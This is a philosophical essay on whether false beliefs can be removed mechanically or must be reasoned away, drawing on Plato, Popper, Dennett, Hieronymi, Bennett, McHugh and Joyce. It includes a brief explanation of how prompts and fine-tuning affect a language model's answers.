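# Can false beliefs be removed mechanically, or must they be reasoned away?

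## What it means to remove a false belief mechanically

To hold a false belief is to take something to be true that is not. The belief guides what its holder infers and does, just as a true one would. Adding, dropping or replacing beliefs is called belief revision, and people mostly do it by noticing evidence and thinking about it. It is less obvious whether revision has to happen that way.

Suppose Ruth believes that the last train home leaves at 11.40 at night, as it did until the railway moved it to 11.10 in the spring. She could lose this false belief in three ways. A drug might erase it while she sleeps, so that she wakes with no opinion about the last train. Or, if her beliefs were stored as a list of sentences that a computer could edit, someone might enter the new time, and a program that deletes older sentences when newer ones contradict them would remove the old one. Or Ruth might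 pass a poster about the new timetable, wonder whether she has the time right, look the train up and change her mind.

### Two senses of "mechanical"

The drug and the program are both mechanical in the ordinary sense, but they have little else in common. The drug is a non-rational intervention, a cause that changes a belief without giving the believer a reason to think it true or false. A blow to the head would be another. The drug's effect depends on which molecules bind where, not on the fact that the belief is about trains. The program carries out algorithmic revision, which applies a fixed rule to existing beliefs and new information to produce new beliefs. The rule works entirely from the content of the sentences, so if Ruth had held no view about the last train, there would have been nothing for the rule to remove.

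A procedure can be mechanical in one sense but not the other. Long division follows a fixed rule, yet every line of the working is a reason for the answer. A head injury can change beliefs without giving reasons, but it follows no rule for revising them. A procedure could also be mechanical in both senses: a program could apply a fixed rule to work out which of Ruth's beliefs ought to go, and a drug could then remove it. The objections therefore need separate handling, because the objection that a pill gives Ruth no reason to change her mind applies only to the drug, and the objection that no fixed rule could foresee every case applies only to the program.

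The line between removing a belief mechanically and reasoning it away is a little blurred. If coffee wakes Ruth up enough to read the poster, a chemical has contributed to the change, but she still changed her mind for a reason she read on the poster. Ruth might also take the drug on purpose, knowing what it does, though it works the same way whoever administers it. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi calls deliberately changing a belief in this way managerial control, as opposed to the evaluative control of someone who reconsiders whether the belief is true.

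Three questions are more useful for sorting these methods than the word "mechanical". The first is whether the method changes the belief. A belief guides inference and action, so what Ruth says is only part of the evidence. If she says the train leaves at 11.10 but stays at a concert until 11.20, she still has the old belief. Losing a belief also differs from coming to think it false. Ruth has no view about the time after taking the drug, but if she looks up the train, she will contradict anyone who tells her it leaves at 11.40.

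The method cannot tell which belief is false by examining the brain alone. If two women in different towns have brains that are exactly alike in everything to do with the last train, but it leaves at 11.40 in one town and 11.10 in the other, one woman can be right and the other wrong. No brain scan, however fine, would show which is which, because the difference is in when the trains leave. An examiner could still find contradictions between a person's beliefs, but a contradiction shows only that at least one of them is false, not which one. The program in the example keeps the newer sentence, so it would delete a true belief if someone had entered a misprint.

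Ruth has other beliefs and plans connected to her belief that the train leaves at 11.40. She thinks she can stay for the encore, she has told a friend that they can travel together, and she remembers catching the train at that time in February. A drug that removed only the belief about the train time would leave her with plans that no longer had a basis, and she might well infer 11.40 from them again within the week.

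### Plato and the road to Larisa

The view that a belief needs reasoning behind it is at least as old as Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). Socrates and Meno are discussing what makes good men useful, and Socrates gives the example of the road to Larisa. A man who knows the way can lead others there, but so can a man who has never made the journey and happens to have the right opinion about it. Meno agrees that the second man's guidance will be "just as good", then wonders why anyone should prize knowledge above true opinion.

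Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, the legendary sculptor whose figures could move. The statues run away unless their owner ties them up, and a statue that will not stay is worth little. True opinions do good for as long as they remain, but they slip out of the soul until one ties them down "with causal reasoning". The phrase could mislead a modern reader, since a drug is a cause too. Haslanger's *Text Analysis Presentation*, a handout for a university course on ancient philosophy, uses a translation with the plainer phrase "an account of the reason why". One ties an opinion down by working out why it is true. Once tied down, opinions become knowledge, and they last. Socrates identifies this tying with recollection, as he and Meno had agreed earlier. He offers much of this as conjecture, but he claims to know that right opinion and knowledge differ.

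The passage is about keeping true opinions, but it applies indirectly to false ones because removing a false belief usually means replacing it with a true one. It also supports part of the case for the pill and the program. If Ruth only needs to catch tonight's train, a correct time put in her head by a drug will serve her as well as one she looked up. But if a colleague later insists on 11.40, the Ruth who checked can explain that the timetable changed in the spring, while a Ruth who woke up with the right time can offer only her conviction. Plato describes a further drawback in the case of statesmen such as Themistocles. On Socrates's account, they guided their cities by good opinion without knowledge, much as soothsayers "utter many a true thing when inspired", and so could not make others like themselves.

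The argument is weaker as a claim about how long beliefs last. Plenty of beliefs, including false ones, last for life without any reasoning to support them, and a chemical might in principle fix an opinion more firmly than an argument does. Plato's case is better read as a claim about what happens when a belief is challenged. Someone who knows why a belief is true can keep it when the objection is bad and has some chance of giving it up when the objection is good, whereas a belief fixed by a chemical would hold equally in both cases.

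### The bucket and the searchlight

The twentieth-century philosopher of science Karl Popper asked how a mind acquires beliefs rather than what keeps them in place, and he contrasted two theories. *Searching for the Searchlight Theory* (ter Hark, 2003) describes the bucket theory, which Popper named to mock it, as the view that the mind starts as an empty vessel and the senses gradually fill it with information. In Popper's own searchlight theory, expectations and problems come before observations and light up a certain area, so the observer knows what to look for.

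In his intellectual autobiography, *Unended Quest*, Popper writes, "All observation is an activity with an aim". On this view, all experience is active exploration in search of regularities. Ruth may have walked past the railway's poster every day for a month, among forty others, but it became evidence about her train only when she had a question about the train.

On the bucket picture, a false belief is bad content, and the natural remedy is to remove or replace it, which is roughly what the drug does. On the searchlight picture, it is an expectation that guides further observation, and a person drops it when she observes something it ruled out. Popper held that criticism always needs an earlier "dogmatic" phase, in which an expectation forms, because otherwise error elimination has nothing to work on. A drug that erased Ruth's belief that the train leaves at 11.40 would also erase the expectation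 that the poster was going to contradict. This may be a smaller loss than it sounds, since a person who knows that she has no idea when the train leaves is likely to look it up.

Popper describes one kind of learning that is mechanical. A newly hatched gosling adopts the first moving thing it sees as its mother, a process the zoologist Konrad Lorenz called imprinting. The sight only triggers an expectation that was largely there already, and nothing later corrects it. The first moving thing is normally the mother goose, but if it is a person, the gosling follows the person instead, because the mechanism cannot distinguish the two. Popper conjectured that human learning also begins by jumping to an expectation in this way but normally goes on to a critical phase, in which people replace expectations that fail with new ones. He noticed exceptions, dogmas so entrenched that no failed expectation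 could shake them, and was inclined to regard them as a kind of neurotic aberration.

Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, compresses the process into a schema:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

In Popper's schema, a problem (P₁) leads to a tentative theory (TT). Argument or experimental test then eliminates errors in the theory (EE), which raises new problems (P₂). Popper thought that criticism in the full sense requires language, because people can examine a claim together only after someone has stated it in speech or writing. Scientists can then eliminate a false theory and survive, whereas the believer, animal or human, "perishes with his false beliefs". In that essay he is interested in theories and arguments rather than states of mind, and he says that traditional philosophy of knowledge paid too much attention to belief. But the schema also applies easily to Ruth, who has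 a problem (getting home), a tentative answer and a timetable to test it against.

Error elimination does not by itself show which belief is at fault. When Uranus did not follow the orbit astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory, they could have abandoned the theory. Instead, they supposed that an unknown outer planet was disturbing the orbit, and Neptune was later discovered. Popper advised rejecting changes that save a theory by making it less testable, such as denying that a black swan is a swan, and allowing those that add a testable claim, such as the existence of a new planet. This advice helps decide where to look next, but the astronomers still had to find the planet.

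The searchlight theory can apply to computers as well as living minds. Popper's own example of trial and error is long division by 74,856, a number whose multiplication table nobody knows by heart. He says a computer could try digits at random and throw out the wrong ones, but it would do better to register whether its first digit was too large or too small and narrow the range accordingly. This second method eliminates errors by following an algorithm. The searchlight theory is therefore a much stronger objection to putting beliefs into a passive mind than to revising them by rule. Its remaining objection to rules is narrower. Division offers ten known digits to choose from, but in other problems, Popper says, everything depends on breaking out of the range of answers assumed at the start, and he doubted that there could be a theory of how to do that successfully.

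Popper took credit for these ideas and dated his early work on them to 1921–1926. Ter Hark argues that Popper borrowed the searchlight from the psychologist Otto Selz, and finds its earliest traces in Popper's unpublished 1928 dissertation. Who thought of it first doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

### Reasoning as a physical process

But Ruth's reasoning has physical effects. She walks to the station at eleven because she worked out that the train leaves at 11.10. As far as anyone can tell, physical effects have complete physical causes. It would be odd if each of her steps had two separate and sufficient causes, one in her brain and one in a mind apart from it. So her reasoning is itself something that happens in her brain. It takes her brain from one physical state to another, and any state that one physical process can bring about, another could in principle bring about too.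 A precise enough intervention could therefore leave Ruth in exactly the state she would have reached by studying the timetable for an evening.

Like the pill, the poster is a physical object, and it acted on Ruth by reflecting light into her eyes. If both are physical causes, it is fair to ask in what sense only the poster gave her a reason.

A dualist, who holds that mind and body are distinct, can reject one of the premises, either by denying that thoughts move legs or by allowing gaps in the physical explanation. Neither option is attractive, and neither is needed to distinguish the poster from the pill. The two differ physically in what their effects depend on. If the railway had moved the train to 11.25, the poster would have shown that time and Ruth would now believe it. The drug would have erased her belief in 11.40 whatever the railway did.

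This difference limits what the argument proves. It shows that something other than reasoning could change the belief, at least in principle, but not how the intervention comes to install 11.10 rather than 11.25. A person or machine has to find out the time from the railway, and that is inquiry wherever it takes place. Fitting the new time to the rest of Ruth's beliefs raises another problem. If she had spent the evening with the timetable, she would remember doing so. If the intervention supplies that memory, it replaces one false belief with another. If it leaves the memory out, she has the right time but no idea how she learned it, and she may easily lose the belief, like one of Daedalus's statues that runs away unless tied down.

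Algorithmic revision gives the defender of mechanism a better argument. Many philosophers hold that a mind is an information-processing system and that a state counts as a belief because of what it does, whatever it is made of. If they are right, Ruth was running a very complicated procedure when she checked, and a computer that ran the same procedure on the same evidence would be reasoning as much as she was. Reasoning and mechanism would then be compatible, and the dispute would be over which procedures are good enough and how much information they need from the world to correct a mistake.

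Language models make part of this practical, because engineers can read and rewrite every number inside them. A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, a word or a piece of a word at a time. It does this with a neural network, a very large set of simple arithmetical steps. Training sets certain numbers in those steps, called weights. Developers run the network over a great deal of text while an automatic procedure adjusts each weight in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable. The prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it. A user who pastes in the new timetable can get the right time from a model whose weights make 11.40 the likelier answer, but this doesn't change the weights, and the model may well answer 11.40 again in a new conversation without the timetable. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained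 model on a chosen set of texts, does change the weights, so its effects carry over into later conversations. A prompt can contain evidence for the new time, while an engineer who overwrites weights directly supplies none, though it is disputed whether a language model has beliefs that evidence could bear on.

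## A surgeon writes one belief into a brain

To change one of Ruth's beliefs, a surgeon would first have to find it. That would be easiest if her brain stored each belief as a separate written sentence that a skilled enough surgeon could locate and read. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that brains work like this, and in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975) he tested the idea by imagining a surgeon who adds a sentence.

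### Beliefs as sentences in the brain

Dennett reprinted the essay in his collection *Brainstorms* (1978). It begins with Sam, a reputable art critic who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know the paintings are bad and be helping his son out of loyalty, or his love for his son may keep him from seeing their faults. If he would never admit to the first, nothing he says or does will show which is true. Many people feel that Sam must believe one or the other, and that the answer must be somewhere in his brain. If so, a scientist could match Sam's brain states to the beliefs he admits to, work out the code and use it to read the ones he hides.

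Dennett calls this the brain-writing hypothesis. He takes a simple version from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, in which the brain keeps representations of things believed in one place and of things desired in another. The best-known theory of this kind is Jerry Fodor's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor took mental representations to be sentences in an internal "language of thought". This language has words and a grammar, though it need not resemble English, so a brain that can represent giraffes and mammals can combine the two to store the fact that giraffes are mammals.

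Dennett argues that the hypothesis is worth testing only if the code has a grammar that an investigator could learn and words that differ physically in ways instruments could detect. Some mechanism must also read the sentences and connect them to action. The sentences must mostly agree with each other and with the person's life. If a translation of someone's brain produced the sentence "My brother is an only child", and he refused to say that, the translator should suspect the translation.

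### Tom's brother in Cleveland

Anyone who can read brain writing ought to be able to write it too. In Dennett's thought experiment, a surgeon writes "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" into the brain of Tom, an only child. The surgeon can rewire as much and as delicately as he likes. Later, a friend asks Tom whether he has any brothers or sisters. Tom says he has an older brother living in Cleveland, and the friend asks for the brother's name.

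The surgeon wrote nothing about the brother's name. Tom may stop, remember that he has no brother, and wonder why he said he did. Or he may say he doesn't know the name. If the friend then asks how old the brother is, Tom can say only that his brother must be older than he is. If the friend asks whether they grew up together, Tom says no, because he is an only child, and adds that he has an older brother living in Cleveland.

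Dennett thinks the surgeon has failed in both cases. If Tom withdraws the claim, then it vanished as soon as he thought about it. If he insists on it, he is repeating a sentence he can't connect to anything else he knows. Dennett compares the writing in Tom's brain to a tumour that makes him assent.

Dennett credits Joan Straumanis with another possibility in a footnote. Tom might unconsciously make up further beliefs to protect the inserted one from his other beliefs, much as an oyster coats a piece of grit. Dennett's later spoken version, *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, presents this outcome first. The patient announces that his brother is called Alfonso, drives a taxi, and has a wife and two children in the suburbs. Psychologists call this confabulation, making things up without intending to deceive. The patient may well now believe that he has a brother, but he also believes the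 details he made up, so the operation has still not added one belief by itself.

### The argument from holism

Dennett concludes that beliefs "come in systems". Anyone can write a sentence on a slip of paper and put it in a drawer, but a belief has its content and its role only through its links to many others. This view is called holism about belief. Applied to Tom, the argument runs roughly as follows:

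1. If Tom believes that he has an older brother in Cleveland, he is in a state that guides what he infers, says and does about that brother.
2. A state can do this only in combination with many other beliefs, for instance that his parents had a child before him and that he could visit this person in Ohio.
3. An operation that adds one sentence and changes nothing else leaves Tom without many of these beliefs, and with others that contradict the sentence.
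4. If Tom still reasons well, he will notice the trouble and give up the claim. If he can't notice it, the sentence isn't guiding him as a belief would.
5. So no operation can give Tom this belief by adding it alone.

Holism is the second premise, and the conclusion doesn't follow from it without the third. Even if a belief can't exist without others, a surgeon could add it by itself to a brain that already holds those others. Suppose the patient had grown up in an orphanage and knew nothing about his parents. "I don't know his name" would then be a sensible answer, and the new belief would contradict nothing he remembered. He would have trouble only when the friend asked how he had found out. Changing Ruth's train time from 11.40 to 11.10 would be easier still, since she already knows what trains and timetables are and would have only a few plans to correct. The surgeon has to write more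 if the new belief fits badly with what the patient already believes, and Dennett's example fits very badly.

Fodor rejected holism about meaning altogether. He argued that if the content of every belief depended on all the others, two people who disagreed about anything would share no beliefs, and Tom could not change his mind about lunch without changing what he believed about Cleveland. This is a serious objection to the extreme version of holism, but the argument about Tom requires only that a belief depend on many others, which still allows people who disagree about some things to share many beliefs.

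### Deleting a real brother

Deleting a belief raises the same difficulty. Suppose that Anna really has an older brother, Martin, who lives in Cleveland, and that a surgeon finds and deletes the sentence recording this. Anna still remembers Martin's wedding, has booked a flight to see him at Thanksgiving and resents that he had the bigger bedroom. When someone asks whether she has siblings, she will probably work out the answer before she notices that it was missing. If her reasoning is damaged, she may describe the wedding of her parents' son and deny that she has a brother. Or she may confabulate and say that Martin is a cousin who lived with them.

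There may not even be a sentence to delete, because people believe far more than a brain could store one item at a time. Dennett points out that he believes that New York is not on the moon, that tweed coats are not made of salt, and indefinitely many other such things. The artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky had estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. Dennett thinks this is much too low if every belief needs its own entry. A brain could instead store a core of sentences and deduce the rest when needed. Anna's brain might store only Martin's birthday, his parents and his address, and work out from these that she has an older brother in Cleveland. Even if the surgeon found that conclusion stored and removed it, she would soon deduce it again.

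To remove the belief for good, the surgeon would have to remove what supports it, and Anna uses much of that for other things. If she met her husband at Martin's wedding, she can't forget the wedding without forgetting how they met. Even then, Martin will still ring on Sunday, which would give her new evidence for the belief.

A false belief can have just as many connections. If Martin were really a cousin whom Anna's parents had passed off as her brother, her memories of the wedding, the flight and the bedroom would still be of real events. A surgeon who wanted to remove only the falsehood would have to leave these memories in place and change what Anna concludes from them about Martin. Anna would make much the same change herself if her parents told her the truth.

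### Delusions and divided minds

Some real beliefs seem to persist with very little support from a person's other beliefs. In the Capgras delusion, the patient believes that an identical-looking impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a husband or wife. The delusion can follow a brain injury, and some patients reason normally about most other subjects. They may even admit that the story sounds unlikely. Many never search for the missing person or report the disappearance, though we would expect them to if the belief were connected to their other beliefs in the usual way. Argument rarely helps, but antipsychotic drugs sometimes do.

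Dennett suggests that a surgeon might be unable to insert a single lasting belief without destroying "a large measure of Tom's rationality", but the damage in Capgras patients can be much narrower than that. A holist could reply that the patient doesn't really believe in the impostor and is only repeating a sentence, as Tom would be if he insisted that he was an only child with a brother. But some patients refuse to live with the supposed impostor, and a few have attacked one, so it is hard to say that they are only repeating a sentence.

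A better reply is that the Capgras belief is poorly connected to the patient's other beliefs but closely connected to his experience. On one common explanation, he still recognises his wife's face but no longer has the emotional response that normally goes with it. She therefore feels wrong to him every time he sees her, which gives the belief fresh support. Nothing Tom experiences similarly supports his belief that he has a brother. A surgeon who wanted to copy the delusion might do better to give Tom a recurring feeling that someone is missing from the family photographs than to implant the belief directly, and Tom might then conclude on his own that he has a brother.

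Other philosophers think that ordinary beliefs are also divided into fragments. Each fragment is fairly consistent internally, and a person relies on different fragments in different situations. Ruth might tell a visitor that the last train now leaves at 11.10 and, an hour later, plan her own evening as if it left at 11.40. If Tom's mind works like this, the inserted sentence could guide him when he fills in a form about his family, while his memories of growing up alone guide him everywhere else.

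If someone asked Tom his brother's name, the two fragments would come together and he would face the choice Dennett describes, but years may pass before anyone asks. Dennett's account allows for beliefs that go unexamined, because he says that a belief is something its holder has endorsed "by commission or omission" as fitting with the rest of what he believes. Most people never examine most of their beliefs. If letting a belief stand is enough to endorse it, Tom may endorse the belief that he has a brother in Cleveland just by never thinking about it.

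### Writing more sentences

Someone who accepts a language of thought can answer Dennett more directly by saying that the surgeon should also have written in a name, a birthday and a shared childhood, and deleted whatever contradicted them. Dennett accepts this in the 1975 essay, where he says Tom's case shows that a surgeon could wire in one belief only by wiring in many others that fit with it, not that brain writing or wiring in beliefs is impossible. In the spoken version he goes further and calls any theory of belief that isn't holistic "a non-starter". The thought experiment doesn't support that claim, because a brain could store its sentences separately even if each of them guided behaviour only with the help of the others.

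Defenders of inner sentences can also say that Tom briefly had the belief. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true, and Tom seems to regard it as true that he has a brother until the friend asks for a name. Dennett is not entirely consistent on this point. In the 1975 essay he denies that the surgeon has wired in a new belief, but in "Mechanism and Responsibility", another essay in *Brainstorms*, he speaks of an "induced belief" that lasts only a moment once Tom uncovers it. He would hold Tom responsible for anything rash he did in the meantime, because a rational man ought to inspect his beliefs before doing something important. The disagreement is partly about the word "belief", since both sides expect that Tom, if he reasons well, will drop the claim once he examines it.

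The surgeon would not have to write down everything, because Tom can work out for himself that his brother is not on the moon. Dennett argues that this ability can't consist entirely of stored sentences, because the brain would need a mechanism to find and apply them. If that mechanism also relied on sentences, it would need another mechanism, and so on without end. Some of what the brain knows must therefore be built into the way it works. But Tom already has this machinery, and it would work on the surgeon's sentences as it does on others.

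In one version in "Mechanism and Responsibility", the surgeon does the larger job of implanting many beliefs and wiping out others, using carefully placed amnesia to hide where the new beliefs meet the old. Asked for his brother's name, Tom says "Sam" and tells stories from their childhood. Dennett thinks Tom might go a long time before he ran into a serious mismatch. He would excuse Tom for acting on the falsehoods if they were so extensive and fit together so well that a reasonable man taking normal care would not discover them.

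So Dennett's argument counts against inserting a single belief that fits badly with the others, but not against changing many beliefs together. The larger operation gives Tom a false belief that guides him and fits the rest of what he thinks. Socrates wanted to tie opinions down by working out why they were true, but Tom's belief in his brother is tied to other false beliefs, which may hold it in place until he phones his mother and learns the truth.

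The larger operation also requires a lot of reasoning. To write Tom a convincing childhood, the surgeon has to decide where Sam slept, how old their mother was when he was born, and whether Tom would still attribute his shyness to growing up alone. Tom doesn't have to work any of this out, but the surgeon does, unless he has a program that can do it for him. Dennett's argument doesn't rule out such a program.

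Dennett also considers a surgeon who implants in a group of hardened criminals the belief that honesty is the best policy, which may well be true. If they can still weigh evidence afterwards, he says, the surgeon has really implanted a suggestion and removed the prejudices that kept them from accepting it. If they have become rigidly obsessed with honesty, they are no longer fully responsible agents. It would be hard to tell which had happened as long as the evidence favoured honesty. Someone would have to try to talk them out of the belief, with made-up evidence if necessary, to see whether they could change their minds.

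## A pill that produces or removes a belief

Suppose someone overcomes the surgeon's difficulties and makes a pill that gives whoever swallows it a chosen belief, along with the supporting beliefs it needs to hold together. No such pill exists, and real drugs act far less selectively, but imagining one makes it easier to ask what happens when someone takes it on purpose. The pill changes what she believes, but it is less clear how to describe what she did. Choosing the belief seems like making up her mind, but altering her own brain to get it seems more like taking an aspirin.

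### Believing at will

Philosophers have mostly approached this through a related question, whether a person can believe something just by deciding to. Most people can raise their right hand at will, but nobody seems able to believe at will that today is Christmas Day. In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that no believer of any kind could believe at will, so this inability is more than a quirk of human psychology. He contrasted it with blushing, which perhaps nobody can do at will, although it is easy to imagine someone who could.

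His explanation was that beliefs "aim at truth", meaning that to believe something is to take it to be true. Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, quotes the argument at length. Applied to Ruth, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If Ruth could acquire a belief at will, she could acquire it whether or not it was true.
2. She could not then, in full awareness, regard it as something she takes to be true and also know that she had acquired it at will.
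3. So whenever she used this ability, she would have to lose track of having used it.
4. But to have the ability, she would have to know that she had it.
5. She could not know this if she had to believe, of each occasion on which she used it, that it had never happened.
6. So she cannot believe at will.

Jonathan Bennett agreed with the conclusion, but in "Why Is Belief Involuntary?" (1990) he described a community that the argument doesn't rule out. The people of Credam occasionally think it would be good to believe something they don't believe, and some give in to the temptation to will themselves to believe it. A Credamite who does this immediately forgets doing it. If a friend tells him later, he either rejects the evidence or loses the belief. The fifth step of the argument fails because he still knows that he sometimes wills himself to believe things, just as people know that they fall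 asleep every night even though they don't notice the moment it happens.

Bennett's Credamites can only give themselves beliefs that they have already considered and thought had some evidence. The method also fails if the forgetting would force a Credamite to rearrange the rest of his beliefs drastically. He could talk himself into believing that a doubtful business partner is honest, but he could not make himself believe that he has a brother in Cleveland, as in Tom's case.

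A pill combined with amnesia would do for Ruth what a peculiar psychology does for the Credamites. Bennett did not count this as believing at will, because Ruth has to take the pill first. Hieronymi points out that this is an odd place to draw the line, since preparing dinner also involves doing other things first, such as chopping vegetables, and is as voluntary as raising a hand. In a later paper, *Believing at Will* (2009), Hieronymi imagines someone who can make soup just by deciding that there should be some. Her cooking would be easier than other people's but no more voluntary. So if taking a pill isn't believing at will, it is hard to see how shortening the procedure until no pill is needed could make it so.

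### Reasons to believe and reasons to have a belief

Bennett admitted that he had no better argument for Williams's conclusion. Hieronymi offers one, which starts from what a believer has to answer for. If Ruth believes that the butler did it, she is committed to its being true, so other people can ask her what shows that he did it and how this fits with the rest of what she thinks. They can't ask this in the same way if she is only supposing it for the sake of argument.

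A reason, in this account, is a fact or claim that bears on a question. The butler's wish for revenge, for example, bears on whether he is guilty. If Ruth finds his motive, his access to the house and his interest in poisons convincing, she already believes that he is guilty and doesn't have to do anything further. Hieronymi calls such reasons constitutive because they support the commitment that makes up the belief.

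Suppose Ruth's life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, but she thinks he is guilty and is a terrible liar. She has an overwhelming reason to have the belief that he is innocent, since it would save her life. But however convincing she finds this reason, she will conclude from it only that it would be good to believe him innocent. The reason is extrinsic, meaning that it counts in favour of having the belief without bearing on whether the belief is true.

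Whether a reason is constitutive or extrinsic depends on the question it bears on, so one fact can provide both kinds. If it is Friday and the exam is next Wednesday, a student has plenty of time to study, which is a constitutive reason to believe she will do well. Worry would also spoil her weekend, which is an extrinsic reason to believe the same thing.

Extrinsic reasons can be good reasons to take a pill. The blog post *acting upon yourself* (2005) treats it as agreed that moral considerations could mean a person ought to take one. The disagreement is over whether such considerations could ever be reasons for believing something, rather than reasons for causing the belief.

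### Changing one's mind and managing it

These two kinds of reason correspond to the two kinds of control that Hieronymi distinguishes, evaluative and managerial. Someone who believes that the drive to the airport will take forty-five minutes learns that she must leave at rush hour, and reconsiders. As soon as she concludes that the drive will take longer, her belief has changed. This is evaluative control, and nothing can go wrong between her conclusion and the change in her belief. Changing her shoes takes managerial control, because after deciding to change them she still has to do it, and something could stop her.

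Managerial control is the kind people have over cars and coffee cups, but they can also exercise it over their own beliefs. Suppose Ruth can't sleep because friends are driving home through a storm. She wants to believe they are safe so that she can sleep, so she phones them. If they answer from home, she has brought herself to the belief she wanted. She phones because she wants to sleep, but she concludes that they are safe only because she hears them answer.

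A person can manage a belief without bypassing reasons. The phone call and the pill are both managerial, but the call, like the railway's poster, works through reasons. If a stranger picks up and reports an accident, Ruth will believe that instead. Hieronymi suggests in a note that "manipulative" is the better word for cases like the pill, where a person produces a belief without finding good reasons to think it true.

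The case against believing at will follows from these distinctions. To believe at will, Ruth would have to believe for extrinsic reasons. She can't do this by evaluative control, because settling whether a belief would be useful only gives her a view about its usefulness. If she controls the belief in some other way, she must form an intention to make herself believe and carry it out, which produces the belief afterwards.

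The later paper tests this on a Credamite whose special power fails, so that he decides to believe something but doesn't come to believe it. A friend could ask why he wanted the belief, but it would make no sense to ask why he thinks it is true, since he doesn't. By contrast, someone who has decided to make soup is answerable for dirtying a pot even before she starts, because dirtying a pot is part of what she has decided to do. The soup is what the action produces. On this account, the Credamites make themselves believe without any intermediate steps, but, like Ruth, they don't believe at will.

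The argument rests on the claim that nobody can settle a question by finding a reason convincing if she doesn't take that reason to settle it. Hieronymi admits that she can't explain why, because she thinks asking why makes no more sense than asking why one can't subtract two by adding one. Kieran Setiya objected that she fails to distinguish believing something from forming the belief. She replies that forming a belief is no more an action in its own right than believing is. A reader who isn't convinced can still accept that deciding to swallow the pill and being convinced that the belief is true are answers to different questions, so Ruth can answer one without answering the other.

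### After the pill has worked

Hieronymi doesn't claim that pills or surgery could produce a real belief, or that they couldn't. A state produced this way might lack the answerability that makes something a belief. Assuming the pill does work, she describes two possible outcomes.

Ruth might end up with conflicting commitments, believing that her friends were home but also, perhaps in her better moments, finding this implausible. This state is incoherent and unstable, but people do sometimes get into it, and Hieronymi thinks any limits on producing it deliberately are "technological" rather than conceptual.

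Or the pill might keep Ruth from noticing anything she would count as evidence against the new belief, including her memory of taking the pill. As long as she comes across no reason to doubt the belief, she can keep it without being irrational. But if her friends are in hospital, one of them may ring in the morning, and then it matters whether the pill has left Ruth able to respond to evidence, as it does with Dennett's criminals.

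In *Attitudinal Control*, the philosopher Conor McHugh starts from the fact that people blame each other for foolish beliefs but not for headaches, although they can't choose either at will. He explains the difference by the control people exercise when they revise their beliefs "directly for reasons". Someone who recognises evidence that it is raining simply judges that it is raining, without first forming an intention to believe it and then carrying it out. If she needed that intention, she would need an earlier intention to form it, and so on, and reasoning could never start.

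McHugh notes that this roughly corresponds to evaluative control, but he emphasizes reasoning more. Suppose someone offers Ruth a fortune for believing that it rained on Aristotle's thirtieth birthday. She can't reason that she will be paid for believing it and therefore it rained, because such a bad inference would hardly count as reasoning. She might reason from the reward to an intention to acquire the belief, and if she had what he calls a "mental button", she could press it and succeed, but pressing it would not be a step in reasoning. He thinks people are better off without the button, since they would mainly use it to believe things that their evidence doesn't support.

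McHugh, drawing on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on moral responsibility, holds that responding to reasons takes both the capacity to recognise them and the capacity to change one's mind in line with them. Someone with a paranoid delusion fails to recognise reasons against it, and may even take the evidence against it as confirmation. Someone with an implicit prejudice may recognise that nothing supports it, sincerely disavow it, and still have it. McHugh calls this second kind of belief alienated and compares it to an irresistible compulsion.

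A belief can be under this kind of control even if it didn't start in reasoning. Ruth looks at a white wall and believes that it is white without thinking about it, but she could reconsider if she learned that something was wrong with her eyes, and that is enough for McHugh. A belief that began with a pill could perhaps come to meet the same standard. If the pill made Ruth believe that her train leaves at 11.10, but she has since checked the timetable and would change her mind if the timetable changed, the pill is now just part of the belief's history. McHugh adds that the process that forms or sustains the belief must be the believer's own, and he would not count a hidden implant that had taken over her behaviour. But Ruth's reading of the timetable could sustain the belief once the pill had worn off.

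### Learning that a pill caused the belief

The philosopher Richard Joyce puts an ordinary person in an awkward position like that of the Credamite who hears about his own past. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), he imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo and another that makes them believe he lost. A woman who believes that Napoleon lost then discovers that somebody once slipped her the second pill. Joyce thinks this should undermine her faith in the belief and put it on "the dubious list", though it doesn't show that the belief is false.

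Bennett was describing what a Credamite will do when he learns the truth, while Joyce is describing what a person ought to do. Joyce's verdict is easy to agree with, but we still need to explain why it is right.

Normally, Ruth's conviction that Napoleon lost is some evidence that he did, because she probably got it from a teacher or a book, and these are usually right about who won famous battles. Once she learns about the pill, her conviction is no longer evidence either way, because the pill would have made her just as convinced if Napoleon had won. The probability that he lost then depends only on her other evidence. If she remembers that the British later held him on St Helena, and that memory didn't also come from the pill, the probability is still high. If she has no other evidence, she has no more reason to think he lost than to think he won.

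The blog post *On a Certain Kind of Philosophical Error* (2009) objects that someone in the second position still has at least a fifty per cent chance of being right, and so has as much reason to keep the belief as to drop it. A figure of about fifty per cent is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Ruth can drop the belief and have no opinion, which is sensible when the chances are even, as with a coin that has landed out of sight.

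It also matters who slipped her the pill, and why. Suppose a history teacher looked up the battle and, instead of teaching it, gave the whole class the "Napoleon lost" pill. If the books had reported a French victory, he would have given them the "Napoleon won" pill. The pupils' belief depends on the battle through the teacher's reading, much as it would if he had taught the lesson. A pupil who found out all of this would have reason to complain about the teacher, but little reason to doubt that Napoleon lost. Finding out about the pill gives someone reason to doubt the belief when nothing connects the choice of pill to the result of the battle.

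Joyce uses the pills to argue that people have no grounds for holding their moral beliefs. He thinks evolution gave people the capacity for moral judgement because it helped them to cooperate, and this explanation doesn't require any moral judgement to be true. In his view, then, moral beliefs, like the belief from the pill, come from a process that has nothing to do with whether they are true. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. According to *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”*, such arguments assume, roughly, that there is reason to doubt a belief if it comes from a process that doesn't necessarily track the truth, such as wishful thinking or historical accident.

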